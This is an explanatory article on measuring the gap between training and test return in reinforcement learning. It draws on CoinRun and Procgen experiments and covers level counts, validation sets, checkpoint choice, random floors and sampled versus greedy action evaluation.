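# Training return and test return in reinforcement learning: measuring the gap and reading what it says about unseen episodes

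## What training return and test return measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on, such as a game or a simulated robot, is called the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations. In most current work the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward. Researchers often measure how much reward the agent collects in the situations it learned from and again in new ones. The first measurement gives the training return and the second gives the test return, and the two often differ.

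*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game simple enough to show all the parts. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. An episode is one play of a level, and it ends when the character dies, takes the coin or has used up 1,000 time steps. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for taking the coin.

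The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. If the only reward is 10 for taking the coin, each episode returns 10 or 0, and a policy that takes the coin in seven episodes out of ten has an average return of 7. "Return" can mean either the sum for one episode or the average over many, but comparisons need the average because the result of a single episode depends heavily on luck. In the CoinRun experiments, each data point was an average over 10,000 episodes.

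Learning algorithms often maximise a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less. The CoinRun agents learned with a discount of 0.999 per step, so a coin worth 10 that lay 500 steps away counted as about 6.1. Reported scores usually leave the discount out. The Atari 2600 games were the field's main benchmark for many years, and agents commonly learn to play them using a discounted sum. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard score on these games as the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode.

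As late as 2018, according to Cobbe and colleagues, researchers customarily trained and tested agents on the same environments. They therefore had no separate test return to report. Each Atari game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses, and testing it on the same game can hide this. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute, which was built to exploit this determinism. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games.

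Training on levels in a fixed order causes the same problem. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels and tested them on random sequences. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels during training, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress", but the test showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

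### Levels and contexts

A program builds each CoinRun level from a seed, a number that determines the whole layout. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, so an experimenter can set some levels aside for training and still draw new ones at will. Researchers call such an environment procedurally generated. Procgen, the suite of 16 games from the 2019 work, includes CoinRun and generates its levels the same way.

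The usual mathematical model of a single level is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to a whole family of environments. Their definition adds a set C of contexts and a function that maps every context c to a Markov decision process of its own:

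M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ(y | x, a), rᶜ(x), π₀ᶜ)

Every member of the family has the same states S and actions A. The transition probabilities p, the rewards r and the distribution of starting states π₀ may all depend on the context c. Hallak and his co-authors had websites in mind, where the context is a visitor's age, gender or device, and the site has to infer it from the pages the visitor opens. In CoinRun, the context is the seed.

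A context, or level, can change only between episodes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes this rule in its version of the definition by making the context part of the state and giving probability zero to every transition that would change it. The survey also distinguishes contexts from ordinary randomness. If a maze contains a door that opens by chance, the maze is still the same level whether or not the door opens.

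An agent can generalise to positions it has never been in on a familiar level, or to an unfamiliar level. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the first generalising across states and the second generalising across environments, and counts both as important. The test return concerns the second.

### The generalisation gap

Let p(c) be the probability with which each level comes up. The expected return of a policy π over a family of levels is then its expected return on one level, averaged over levels:

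R(π, M) = E over c ~ p(c) of R(π, M(c))

Restricting the family to the training levels gives one such average, and restricting it to the test levels gives another. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the difference:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels)

The gap is positive when the policy earns more on its training levels than on the test levels, and negative when it earns less. Both returns are measured with the same policy π, which does no further learning on the test levels. Suppose a policy in CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10, averages 8.2 on its training levels and 6.9 on the test levels. The gap is 1.3, which means the policy misses the coin in 13 more episodes out of every hundred on the test levels.

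The gap does not show how high either return is. Kirk and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of about zero, and Cobbe and colleagues found that in some Procgen games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both the training and test levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore want the gap reported alongside the test return, never in place of it. They do see a use for the gap in choosing between algorithms. If algorithm A has a higher test return but a much larger gap than algorithm B, they might prefer B for a new setting because its performance should drift less from its training performance. This reasoning applies only if the new setting differs from the test levels, since A is better on levels like those.

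The meaning of a gap also depends on where the test levels come from. If training and test levels are independent draws from one distribution, a policy fixed before the draw has the same expected return on both sets, so its gap averages zero over many draws. A trained policy has been fitted to its training levels, so apart from the luck of the draw, a gap can only come from that fitting. Cobbe and colleagues, whose CoinRun sets share one distribution, could therefore treat the gap as the extent of overfitting, meaning behaviour that works on the training levels because of details that do not recur in new ones.

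The argument fails when the test levels come from a different distribution. The classic example is a robot trained in simulation and tested in the physical world. The test levels may be harder or easier than the training levels, and the gap then reflects that difference as well as any overfitting. If they are easier, the gap can be zero even when the agent generalises poorly. *SegDAC* (2025), a study of agents that must cope with changed visuals, uses "evaluation" for tests on unaltered scenes with samples not seen in training, and "testing" for tests on scenes with visual perturbations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises using separate distributions for training, validation and final testing. For a policy that manages a communications network, this means holding out link failures and rare congestion events as well as random seeds. Such a test covers more of what can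 go wrong in use, but its gap no longer isolates overfitting.

### Logged and re-measured training return

"Training return" refers to two different quantities. While an agent learns, the software commonly logs a running average of the returns of recent episodes. The policy changes during those episodes, so this logged training return averages over several versions of it. Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that it therefore describes no single checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy at one moment). The experimenter obtains the second quantity, the re-measured training return, by freezing one checkpoint and running it on the training levels exactly as on the test levels. Only the re-measured return fits the definition of the gap, which compares the same policy's returns on training and test levels.

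Machado and colleagues nevertheless proposed the average return over the last training episodes (100 in their own benchmark) as the standard score on Atari. They wanted agents that perform well while they learn, and they noted that an agent tested only after training could explore throughout training, score poorly, and then switch to its best behaviour for the evaluation. Their measure is a reasonable way to judge how an agent learns, but comparing it with return on unseen levels introduces a difference that has nothing to do with the levels.

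Adding and subtracting the re-measured training return separates the two effects:

logged training return − test return = (logged − re-measured training return) + (re-measured training return − test return)

The first bracket compares two figures for the same training levels, so it reflects only differences in measurement. The second bracket is the generalisation gap. The left-hand side alone is not enough to work out the value of either bracket.

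The first bracket can be large, and it can be positive or negative. If the policy's expected return rises by g with each episode, the average of the last k episodes is g(k − 1)/2 below the return of the newest policy. With k = 100 and g = 0.02, the difference is 0.99, about a tenth of the reward of 10 for a CoinRun coin. Exploration during training can lower the logged average further, and so can ending training episodes earlier than evaluation episodes. Machado and colleagues mention well-known Atari experiments in which training episodes stopped at the first lost life while evaluation episodes ran to the end of the game. The bracket turns positive when a policy deteriorates late in training, because the average still includes the higher returns from before the decline. This happened to one of Machado and colleagues' own agents in the game Centipede, which reached a high score early and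 then failed to maintain it.

The brackets can mislead in combination. For example, an agent's logged return might be 6.0, while its final checkpoint scores 7.5 when replayed on the training levels and 6.8 on test levels.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logged training return − test return | 6.0 − 6.8 | −0.8 |
| First bracket (measurement) | 6.0 − 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Second bracket (generalisation gap) | 7.5 − 6.8 | +0.7 |

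The agent does worse on new levels than on old ones, taking the coin in seven fewer episodes per hundred, although it appears from the log to do better.

Test returns can also be running averages. Keshari audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven measure returns on held-out levels. Six of those eleven report a running average collected on those levels while the policy was still changing. They compute their training returns the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but neither figure measures the final policy's return. Keshari did not measure how much these averages differ from the returns of a fixed checkpoint.

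### The sign of a return

A negative return does not by itself mean that the policy failed, since many environments give negative rewards. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, adding a constant c to each reward raises every return by cH, whatever the policy does. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the generalisation gap, because cH cancels in the subtraction. With H = 100 and c = 0.5, a training return of −20 and a test return of −35 become +30 and +15, and the gap is still 15. With c = 0.3, they become +10 and −5, which have opposite signs even though the agent behaves the same.

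A policy that picks actions uniformly at random can also have a return well above or below zero. Keshari measured this return, the random floor, on held-out levels and found −2.66 in the Procgen game fruitbot and +3.15 in heist. Heist gives a return of 0 or 10 per level, so random play completes about 32% of levels and a return of +3 is no sign of skill. Cobbe and colleagues put the Procgen games on a common scale with the formula (R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin), where the two constants roughly bound the possible returns of each game. Zero is more useful on this scale but is still set by convention. For example, Keshari's random policy scored −0.34 in coinrun.

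When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to each reward, every step has a reward of 1, and the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can. The same problem would arise in CoinRun. With a bonus of 1 per step and a reward of 10 for the coin, an agent that took the coin after 50 steps would collect 60, while one that stood safely still until the 1,000-step limit would collect 1,000.

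Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also changes the gap. Each return increases by c times the length of the episode, so the new gap equals the old one plus c × (mean length of training episodes − mean length of test episodes). Suppose a policy for the grid world needs 12 steps on its training levels and 20 on test levels. At −1 per step, its returns are −12 and −20, a gap of +8. If c = 2, the reward becomes +1 per step and the same episodes return +12 and +20, a gap of −8. Some evaluation protocols avoid this problem by making all episodes equally long. *SegDAC* follows one from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, which disables early termination so that measured episodes run to their full length even after the agent succeeds.

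## Choosing the training levels and the test levels

To measure a generalisation gap, an experimenter has to choose how many levels the agent trains on, which levels to hold out for the test, and whether to hold out others for tuning. The experimenter also has to check whether the sets are equally hard. Changing only the number of training levels can shrink the gap from more than 30 percentage points to almost nothing.

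### How many training levels

In the 2018 CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in their number of training levels. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and each new episode used a level picked at random from the agent's set. The ninth had an unbounded set, so nearly every episode used a new level. All nine trained for 256 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small, bounded steps. They ran the experiment five times, each time with newly generated training sets. They also compared two neural networks, a small one with three convolutional layers (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN).

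Because all the agents trained for the same time, those with fewer levels repeated each one far more often. The ninth agent played about 2 million levels once each. The same number of episodes comes to about 20,000 plays per level in a set of 100, and about 125 in a set of 16,000. (In their summary for OpenAI, Cobbe and colleagues write of "thousands to millions" of plays per level, which is too high for a run of this length.)

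The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the percentage of episodes in which the agent takes it serves as the return. The averages over the five runs were:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
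| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

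With the small network, Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and some even at 16,000. The 1.66-point gap at 16,000 levels is weak evidence of overfitting, because the agent trained on unbounded levels had a gap of 0.83 points with no fixed set to overfit, and individual runs differed by about that much. The test returns are more convincing, since they rose from 87.58% with 16,000 levels to 90.04% with unbounded levels.

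The number of training levels needed also depends on the agent. At 4,000 levels, the small network has a gap of almost 12 points and the deeper one a gap of less than 2. Several regularisation methods also narrowed the gap at 500 levels. The gap can narrow partly because the agent does worse in training. Between 100 and 8,000 levels, the small network's test return rose by 17 points while its training return fell by more than 10, so well over a third of the narrowing came from worse training results.

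Other environments can need many more levels. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in RandomMazes, where an agent searches mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells and sees only the cells around it. With 16,000 training levels the gap was still 11.7 points, and it disappeared only at 128,000. For the 16 Procgen games, they used sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and trained agents for 200 million steps on each set. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

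### Why more levels can raise the training return

In many Procgen games, training return rose as the training set grew past a certain size. This is unusual because in supervised learning, performance on the training set commonly falls as the set grows, since there is more to fit.

The 2018 work had already reported the effect in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting them all earns another 9. After 2 billion steps, the returns were:

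| Training levels | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 |

The training return falls at first, as expected if the agent can memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, and then rises above its initial value.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training return with larger training sets to an implicit curriculum. The levels vary widely in difficulty, so an agent can earn its first rewards on easy levels and apply what it learned there to harder ones, even though nobody has put the levels in order. This works only if the agent learns skills that transfer between levels, which a larger training set makes more likely.

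Training on a single hard level gives some support to the curriculum account. In eight of the games, the researchers picked one difficult level by hand and trained an agent only on that level. After 200 million steps, the mean return was 0 in all eight games, because an agent that starts out acting at random almost never reaches a reward on such a level. Easier levels evidently help an agent get started. A direct test of the curriculum account would keep the number of levels fixed and vary the mix of difficulties. Whatever the explanation, a poor training return on a small set of levels does not prove that the algorithm is weak, since the same algorithm may do better on the same kind of level when it has more of them to learn from.

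### Levels that exist and levels the agent practises on

A large supply of levels helps only if the agent reaches them. In the fixed-sequence experiment, Cobbe and colleagues started every episode on the same first level. An agent moved on to the next level when it completed one, and the episode ended when it failed. The sequence was endless, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game, and they learned almost nothing general.

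If an agent completes each level with probability 0.8, for example, it meets the first level in every episode but the tenth in only 0.8⁹, or 13%, of them. Most of its experience therefore comes from the first few levels, however many the program could generate. Cobbe and colleagues chose this design because it resembles training on an Atari game. Picking a level at random for each episode, as in the main experiments, avoids this imbalance.

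### Choosing a number in practice

Simpler environments can need fewer levels. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) examined four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent opens doors, finds keys and moves objects. About 1,000 training levels were enough to bring test returns close to training returns. They report that the Procgen games Ninja and Climber need over 10,000, and attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels. The comparison is rough because the Procgen curves come from PPO agents trained for 200 million steps, whereas the MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a method that adds imitation of successful episodes and a bonus for exploring.

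Most Procgen experiments train on far too few levels to close the gap. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 for the hard version of the games and 200 for the easy version, which needs about an eighth of the computing power. They chose 500 because running the full range of set sizes takes a lot of computation and because generalisation begins to appear at around that number. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows this convention, using levels 0 to 199 for training and an endless stream from level 200 onwards for testing. A gap is likely in such an experiment. It is useful for comparing algorithms trained on the same 200 levels, but it does not show how well any of them would generalise from 10,000. To measure that, an experimenter has to train on sets of several sizes and plot both returns against size, as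 in the CoinRun experiment.

### Holding levels out by seed

In a procedurally generated environment, the simplest way to hold out levels is to reserve some seeds. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues test on the full distribution, which includes the training levels. The overlap hardly matters because, with 200 training seeds out of 4.3 billion, only about one test episode in 21 million repeats a training level.

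Reserving seeds fails if different seeds can produce the same level. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which uses agents' network weights to predict how well they generalise, trained each MiniGrid agent on one level and tested it on 1,000 others. MiniGrid offered few possible levels in that set-up, so the experimenters added small random changes to the observations. The same layout can still appear twice with different noise.

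Suppose a generator has K equally likely layouts and training uses n seeds. The chance that a test level has a layout from the training set is 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 1,000 training seeds, this is 63% for 1,000 layouts and still almost 10% for 10,000. The test return would then partly measure memory of the training levels. The problem can be solved by comparing the generated levels instead of their seeds and removing from the test set any that also appear in training.

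Kirk and colleagues have a different objection to relying on seeds. A seed determines the layout, objects, backgrounds and everything else at once, so the experimenter cannot see or set any of them separately. The main choice left is how many seeds to train on. Testing on held-out seeds measures generalisation overall, but it cannot show whether an agent copes with longer levels but fails with unfamiliar backgrounds, for example. It also covers only levels that the generator can produce. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right whatever the seed, so testing on held-out seeds cannot show what an agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

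Kirk and colleagues propose combining generated content with factors that the experimenter controls. They would keep generation because designing enough varied levels by hand is rarely feasible. One of their examples is Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game that generates its floor layouts but lets the experimenter set the visual style. The other is MiniHack, where the experimenter can describe a level in a special language and leave any part of it to the generator.

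### Interpolation and extrapolation

An experimenter who controls a factor such as friction or the mass of an object can test the agent on values inside the training range, which is called interpolation, or outside it, which is called extrapolation.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests both interpolation and extrapolation on six simulated control tasks. In one task, the agent has to hold a pendulum upright, and the pendulum's length and mass can vary around a default of 1. The agent trains on lengths and masses between 0.75 and 1.25. The interpolation test uses new pendulums from the same range, and the extrapolation test uses pendulums whose length and mass both lie between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5.

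Averaged over the six tasks, agents trained with PPO succeeded in 78.22% of episodes when they trained and tested only on the default values, 70.57% for interpolation and 48.37% for extrapolation. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the three figures were 85.54%, 39.68% and 10.36%. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean of three results, two of which come from agents trained only on the default values, so it reflects narrow training as well as extreme tests.

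Part of the drop may also occur because some extreme settings are harder, even for an agent that has trained on them. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in the wider range and fail in the extreme one. They also trained agents directly on the extreme values. Comparing how those agents and agents trained on the middle range perform on extreme values would separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity, but their three summary scores do not include that comparison.

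A third kind of split lies between these two. Kirk and colleagues imagine training an agent with friction varying from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity varying from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has met only separately, which they call combinatorial interpolation. An experimenter who reserves seeds at random cannot set up such a test deliberately.

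### Validation levels

Researchers usually try several learning rates, network sizes and other hyperparameters, and they may save dozens of checkpoints. If they keep the agent with the highest test return, that return will on average be higher than the agent's true return, because they are more likely to pick an agent that got lucky on those particular levels. For example, suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true return of 7.0, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the 20 measured returns will be about 7.4 on average.

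The solution is a third set, the validation levels, on which researchers make all their choices before they look at the test return. *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization* (2020), for example, divided the tasks into separate training, validation and test sets and measured performance on 100 validation episodes after every 10 updates of the model. For each combination of hyperparameters, it averaged the best validation results from three training runs. It then chose the combination with the highest average, took the policies from the moments of best validation performance, and reported their results on the test tasks. The winning validation score is inflated by this selection, so only the test result can serve as an estimate of performance on new tasks.

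Such care is uncommon. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026), a study of insurance reserves, calls tuning "generally an afterthought" in the field. It attributes this to the use of games and simulators, where interaction takes almost no resources, so researchers train agents with many settings on different seeds and keep the settings with the highest average.

Tuning can overfit to the validation levels even when the agent has never trained on them. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes an agent that beat the best existing models in unseen validation environments but did worse than them in a separate set of unseen test environments. A harder test set alone would not explain the reversal, because the other models were tested on it too. The researchers suspect that they fitted their design choices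 to the validation environments. They also expect such cases to be more common than the literature suggests, because a team that gets a poor test result will probably keep changing its model until the result improves, thereby using the test set for validation.

The random seeds used in training cause a similar problem. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and it recommends different seeds for the final runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the idea to whole environments. Researchers tune an algorithm on some environments, then fix the settings and let it learn from scratch on others. This tests the learning algorithm, whereas held-out levels test a trained policy.

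In Procgen, validation levels require only computing time. A researcher could train on levels 0 to 199, tune on levels 1,000 to 1,999 and, after settling all choices, draw the final test levels from 1,000,000 upwards.

### Matching the difficulty of the sets

Two sets of levels from the same generator can still differ in difficulty by chance. In the original CoinRun, each level has a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the difficulty affects the level's length and number of obstacles. A set of 100 levels will contain about 33 of the hardest, give or take 5. Suppose a policy takes the coin on 95% of the easiest levels and 65% of the hardest. If five of the easiest levels are replaced by five of the hardest, the policy's training return falls by 1.5 percentage points with no change in how it plays.

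Drawing a new training set for each run, as in the CoinRun experiment, averages out this luck. The usual Procgen protocol does not, because everyone trains on the same 200 levels. If a game's 200 levels happen to be slightly easy, every published gap for that game is slightly too large. Comparisons between algorithms suffer less, since all the algorithms train on the same levels.

Measuring the random floor on both sets is a quick way to check for a mismatch between them. Keshari found a floor of 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels in heist, and 2.94 and 3.28 in coinrun. Both differences are about as large as their standard errors, so neither is good evidence of a mismatch. Keshari also notes that Procgen picks the subset of levels for an evaluation at random unless the experimenter fixes the seed, so a repeated evaluation may use different levels.

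Testing with a random policy can miss differences in difficulty that matter only to a skilled player. An agent trained on an unbounded set of levels is a more sensitive check, where training one is feasible. It has had no extra training on either set, so if it does better on one by more than chance would explain, that set is easier.

With controlled factors, the same behaviour can earn different rewards in the training and test sets. Packer and colleagues note that a heavier torso changes how much energy a simulated robot uses, and therefore its reward, even if it walks just as far. They counted successes instead, such as walking 20 metres, so that results were comparable across settings.

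## Measuring both returns on the same terms

With the levels chosen, an experimenter still has to run the agent on both sets, and careless differences in procedure can change the size of the gap or even its sign. A fair measurement takes seven steps:

1. Freeze one checkpoint and stop all learning.
2. Choose an action rule and use it on both sets of levels. The agent either samples each action from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable one (greedy).
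3. Seed every random draw, including the one that picks the levels.
4. Run the same evaluation code on both sets, with the same limit on episode length.
5. Run a uniformly random policy through that code on the same levels, which gives a random floor for each set.
6. Choose the statistical tests before looking at the results.
7. Repeat with several independently trained agents.

Steps 1 to 6 follow the recommendations of Keshari, whose Procgen experiments also supply much of the evidence for them. Keshari trained PPO agents for 8 million steps on 200 levels of the easy version of each of eight games. Each game had six agents, three for each of two neural networks. Every final checkpoint played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels, under both action rules. The random policy played the same levels. Further runs on starpilot, heist and fruitbot lasted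 25 million steps.

### Choosing the checkpoint

An agent's return does not rise steadily during training, because each policy collects the data for the next update and a bad update can undo earlier progress. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules that software libraries use to decide which policy to keep: the last one, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one with the best results in separate validation episodes. Recent training episodes can come from several policies, so judging by them has the same flaw as using the logged training return.

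To compare rules for choosing which policy to keep, the researchers trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. They estimated the return of every policy produced during training, using 500 starting states. The usual rules could keep a policy considerably worse than the best one produced. The researchers recommend choosing with validation episodes, with a cap on computing time.

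Their tasks had no separate training and test levels. When there are two sets, the rule for choosing a checkpoint can also distort the gap. Picking the checkpoint with the highest training return widens the gap, because it favours policies that did well on the training levels by chance or overfitted to them. Picking the one with the highest test return narrows it. Using the last checkpoint, or the best one on separate validation levels, avoids both problems.

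The last checkpoint can still be a noisy choice. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), agents trained with DQN, a method that learns a value for each action, had greedy returns that varied a lot over their last 20 checkpoints. The median standard deviation was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's proposed method. Averaging over the last few checkpoints reduces this noise, but the average then describes a stretch of training rather than a single policy. The gap is still fair if the same checkpoints play both sets of levels.

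### Sampled and greedy actions

Keshari's agents had very different held-out returns under the two action rules, although the network weights and the levels were the same:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
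| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In miner, the sampled policy scored five times as high as a random policy, while the greedy version of the same weights scored about half as high as a random policy. All six agents showed this pattern. An experimenter who tested only greedy actions would conclude that training had left the agents worse than random on new levels.

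Keshari proposes two explanations. One is that greedy play gets stuck. If a policy slightly favors "right" in one cell of a maze and "left" in the next, a greedy agent moves back and forth between the two cells until time runs out, while an agent that samples its actions eventually takes a different one and escapes. The other is that several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects. In miner, three of them move left. If a policy gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and gives "up" 0.25, the agent moves left 60% of the time when it samples but always goes up when it plays greedily.

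To separate the explanations, Keshari first identified equivalent actions by copying 400 states per game, trying every action from each copy, and comparing the images and rewards over five steps. The games had between 4 and 11 distinct actions. Keshari then tested a modified greedy rule that adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable group. This rule should have raised the returns if split probabilities were the problem. It chose a different group of actions on 38% of steps in miner and 73% in heist, but the returns fell slightly further, to 0.47 and 0.08.

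The result suggests that split probabilities are not the main cause, but it is weak evidence that agents get stuck, which the experiment did not measure directly. The grouping of actions may also be faulty. In starpilot, where the two ordinary rules gave similar results, the return fell from 17.89 to 14.70 under the modified rule. The drop could be chance, or some actions that looked equivalent during random play could have different effects in the states a trained agent reaches.

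Whether actions are sampled or chosen greedily matters little when the policy nearly always favours one action strongly. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) reports similar results for both methods and gives this as one of the reasons. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, and for 15 actions it ranges from 0 to ln 15, or about 2.71. Keshari's starpilot agents averaged 1.79 and the heist agents 2.57. High entropy does not prove that an agent has failed to learn, because the agent may be spreading probability over equivalent actions. This accounted for about two thirds of the miner agents' average entropy of 2.09.

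Greedy actions can also be better, as they were in fruitbot. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), removing the sampling noise at test time raised a motion-tracking reward for simulated robots from 38.4 to 45.5. But Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents tend to do better with occasional random actions than with purely greedy ones. So no fixed correction can convert a sampled return into a greedy one. Sampled evaluation measures the policy that PPO trained, but greedy evaluation makes sense if the agent will act greedily in use.

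Mixing the rules is far worse than choosing either one. In miner, the sampled returns were 7.48 in training and 5.93 on held-out levels, and the greedy returns were 1.21 and 0.60:

| Training levels | Held-out levels | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled, 7.48 | Sampled, 5.93 | +1.55 |
| Greedy, 1.21 | Greedy, 0.60 | +0.61 |
| Sampled, 7.48 | Greedy, 0.60 | +6.88 |
| Greedy, 1.21 | Sampled, 5.93 | −4.72 |

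The last two figures mostly reflect the change of rule. Keshari's audit of Procgen code found no project that mixed rules in this way. All eleven projects that test on held-out levels sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the family that includes PPO), but nine never state a rule where the evaluation code picks an action. Three of the nine rely on a default setting, and the other six, the ones that report running averages, reuse the training loop's sampling step. A researcher could therefore easily change one of the two measurements without noticing that the rule had changed too. The audit covers only released code, so it does not show that any published number is wrong.

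### Seeding and counting

Even with the checkpoint and action rule fixed, a result can depend on which levels are drawn. Keshari compared the held-out returns of the two neural networks in heist after 25 million steps, using three random draws of levels. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the networks were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. It ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the three draws, so a researcher with only one draw could have found the difference significant or not, depending on the draw. Keshari seeded all three draws and averaged over them.

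Seeding lets other people repeat the evaluation exactly, but, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, it does not show that the result would hold with other seeds.

How the code counts episodes also affects the measured return. Evaluation code usually runs many copies of a game in parallel. If it stops after the first 128 episodes to finish, it counts too many short ones, such as early deaths. Keshari's code instead balanced the number of episodes from each copy. The limit on episode length can skew the return too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill. The same algorithm looked better and more consistent with the short limits because they cut off its worst episodes. Using a shorter limit on only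 the training levels or only the test levels would therefore create a gap by itself.

### Reading the gap against the random floor

Heist shows why the random floor belongs beside the gap. After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents had these average returns with sampled actions:

| | Training levels | Held-out levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
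| Policy minus floor | +3.40 | −0.15 | 3.55 |

At 10 per completed level, the agents completed about 69% of the training levels, against 35% for random play, and 30% of new levels, against 32% for random play. They scored 3.40 above random play in training and not measurably above it on new levels. The gap of 3.94 alone could also mean that the agents had learned a good deal about heist in general and even more about their training levels, but the comparison with random play largely rules that out.

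The 95% interval for the held-out difference runs from −0.73 to +0.44, so the agents might complete up to about four more new levels in a hundred than random play does. Even if the difference of 0.39 between the two floors is not due to chance, it could explain only a small part of the gap.

In the original Procgen experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, held-out return in the easy version of heist also ended near 2, which is close to or below chance, so the absence of transfer in heist is probably not specific to Keshari's agents.

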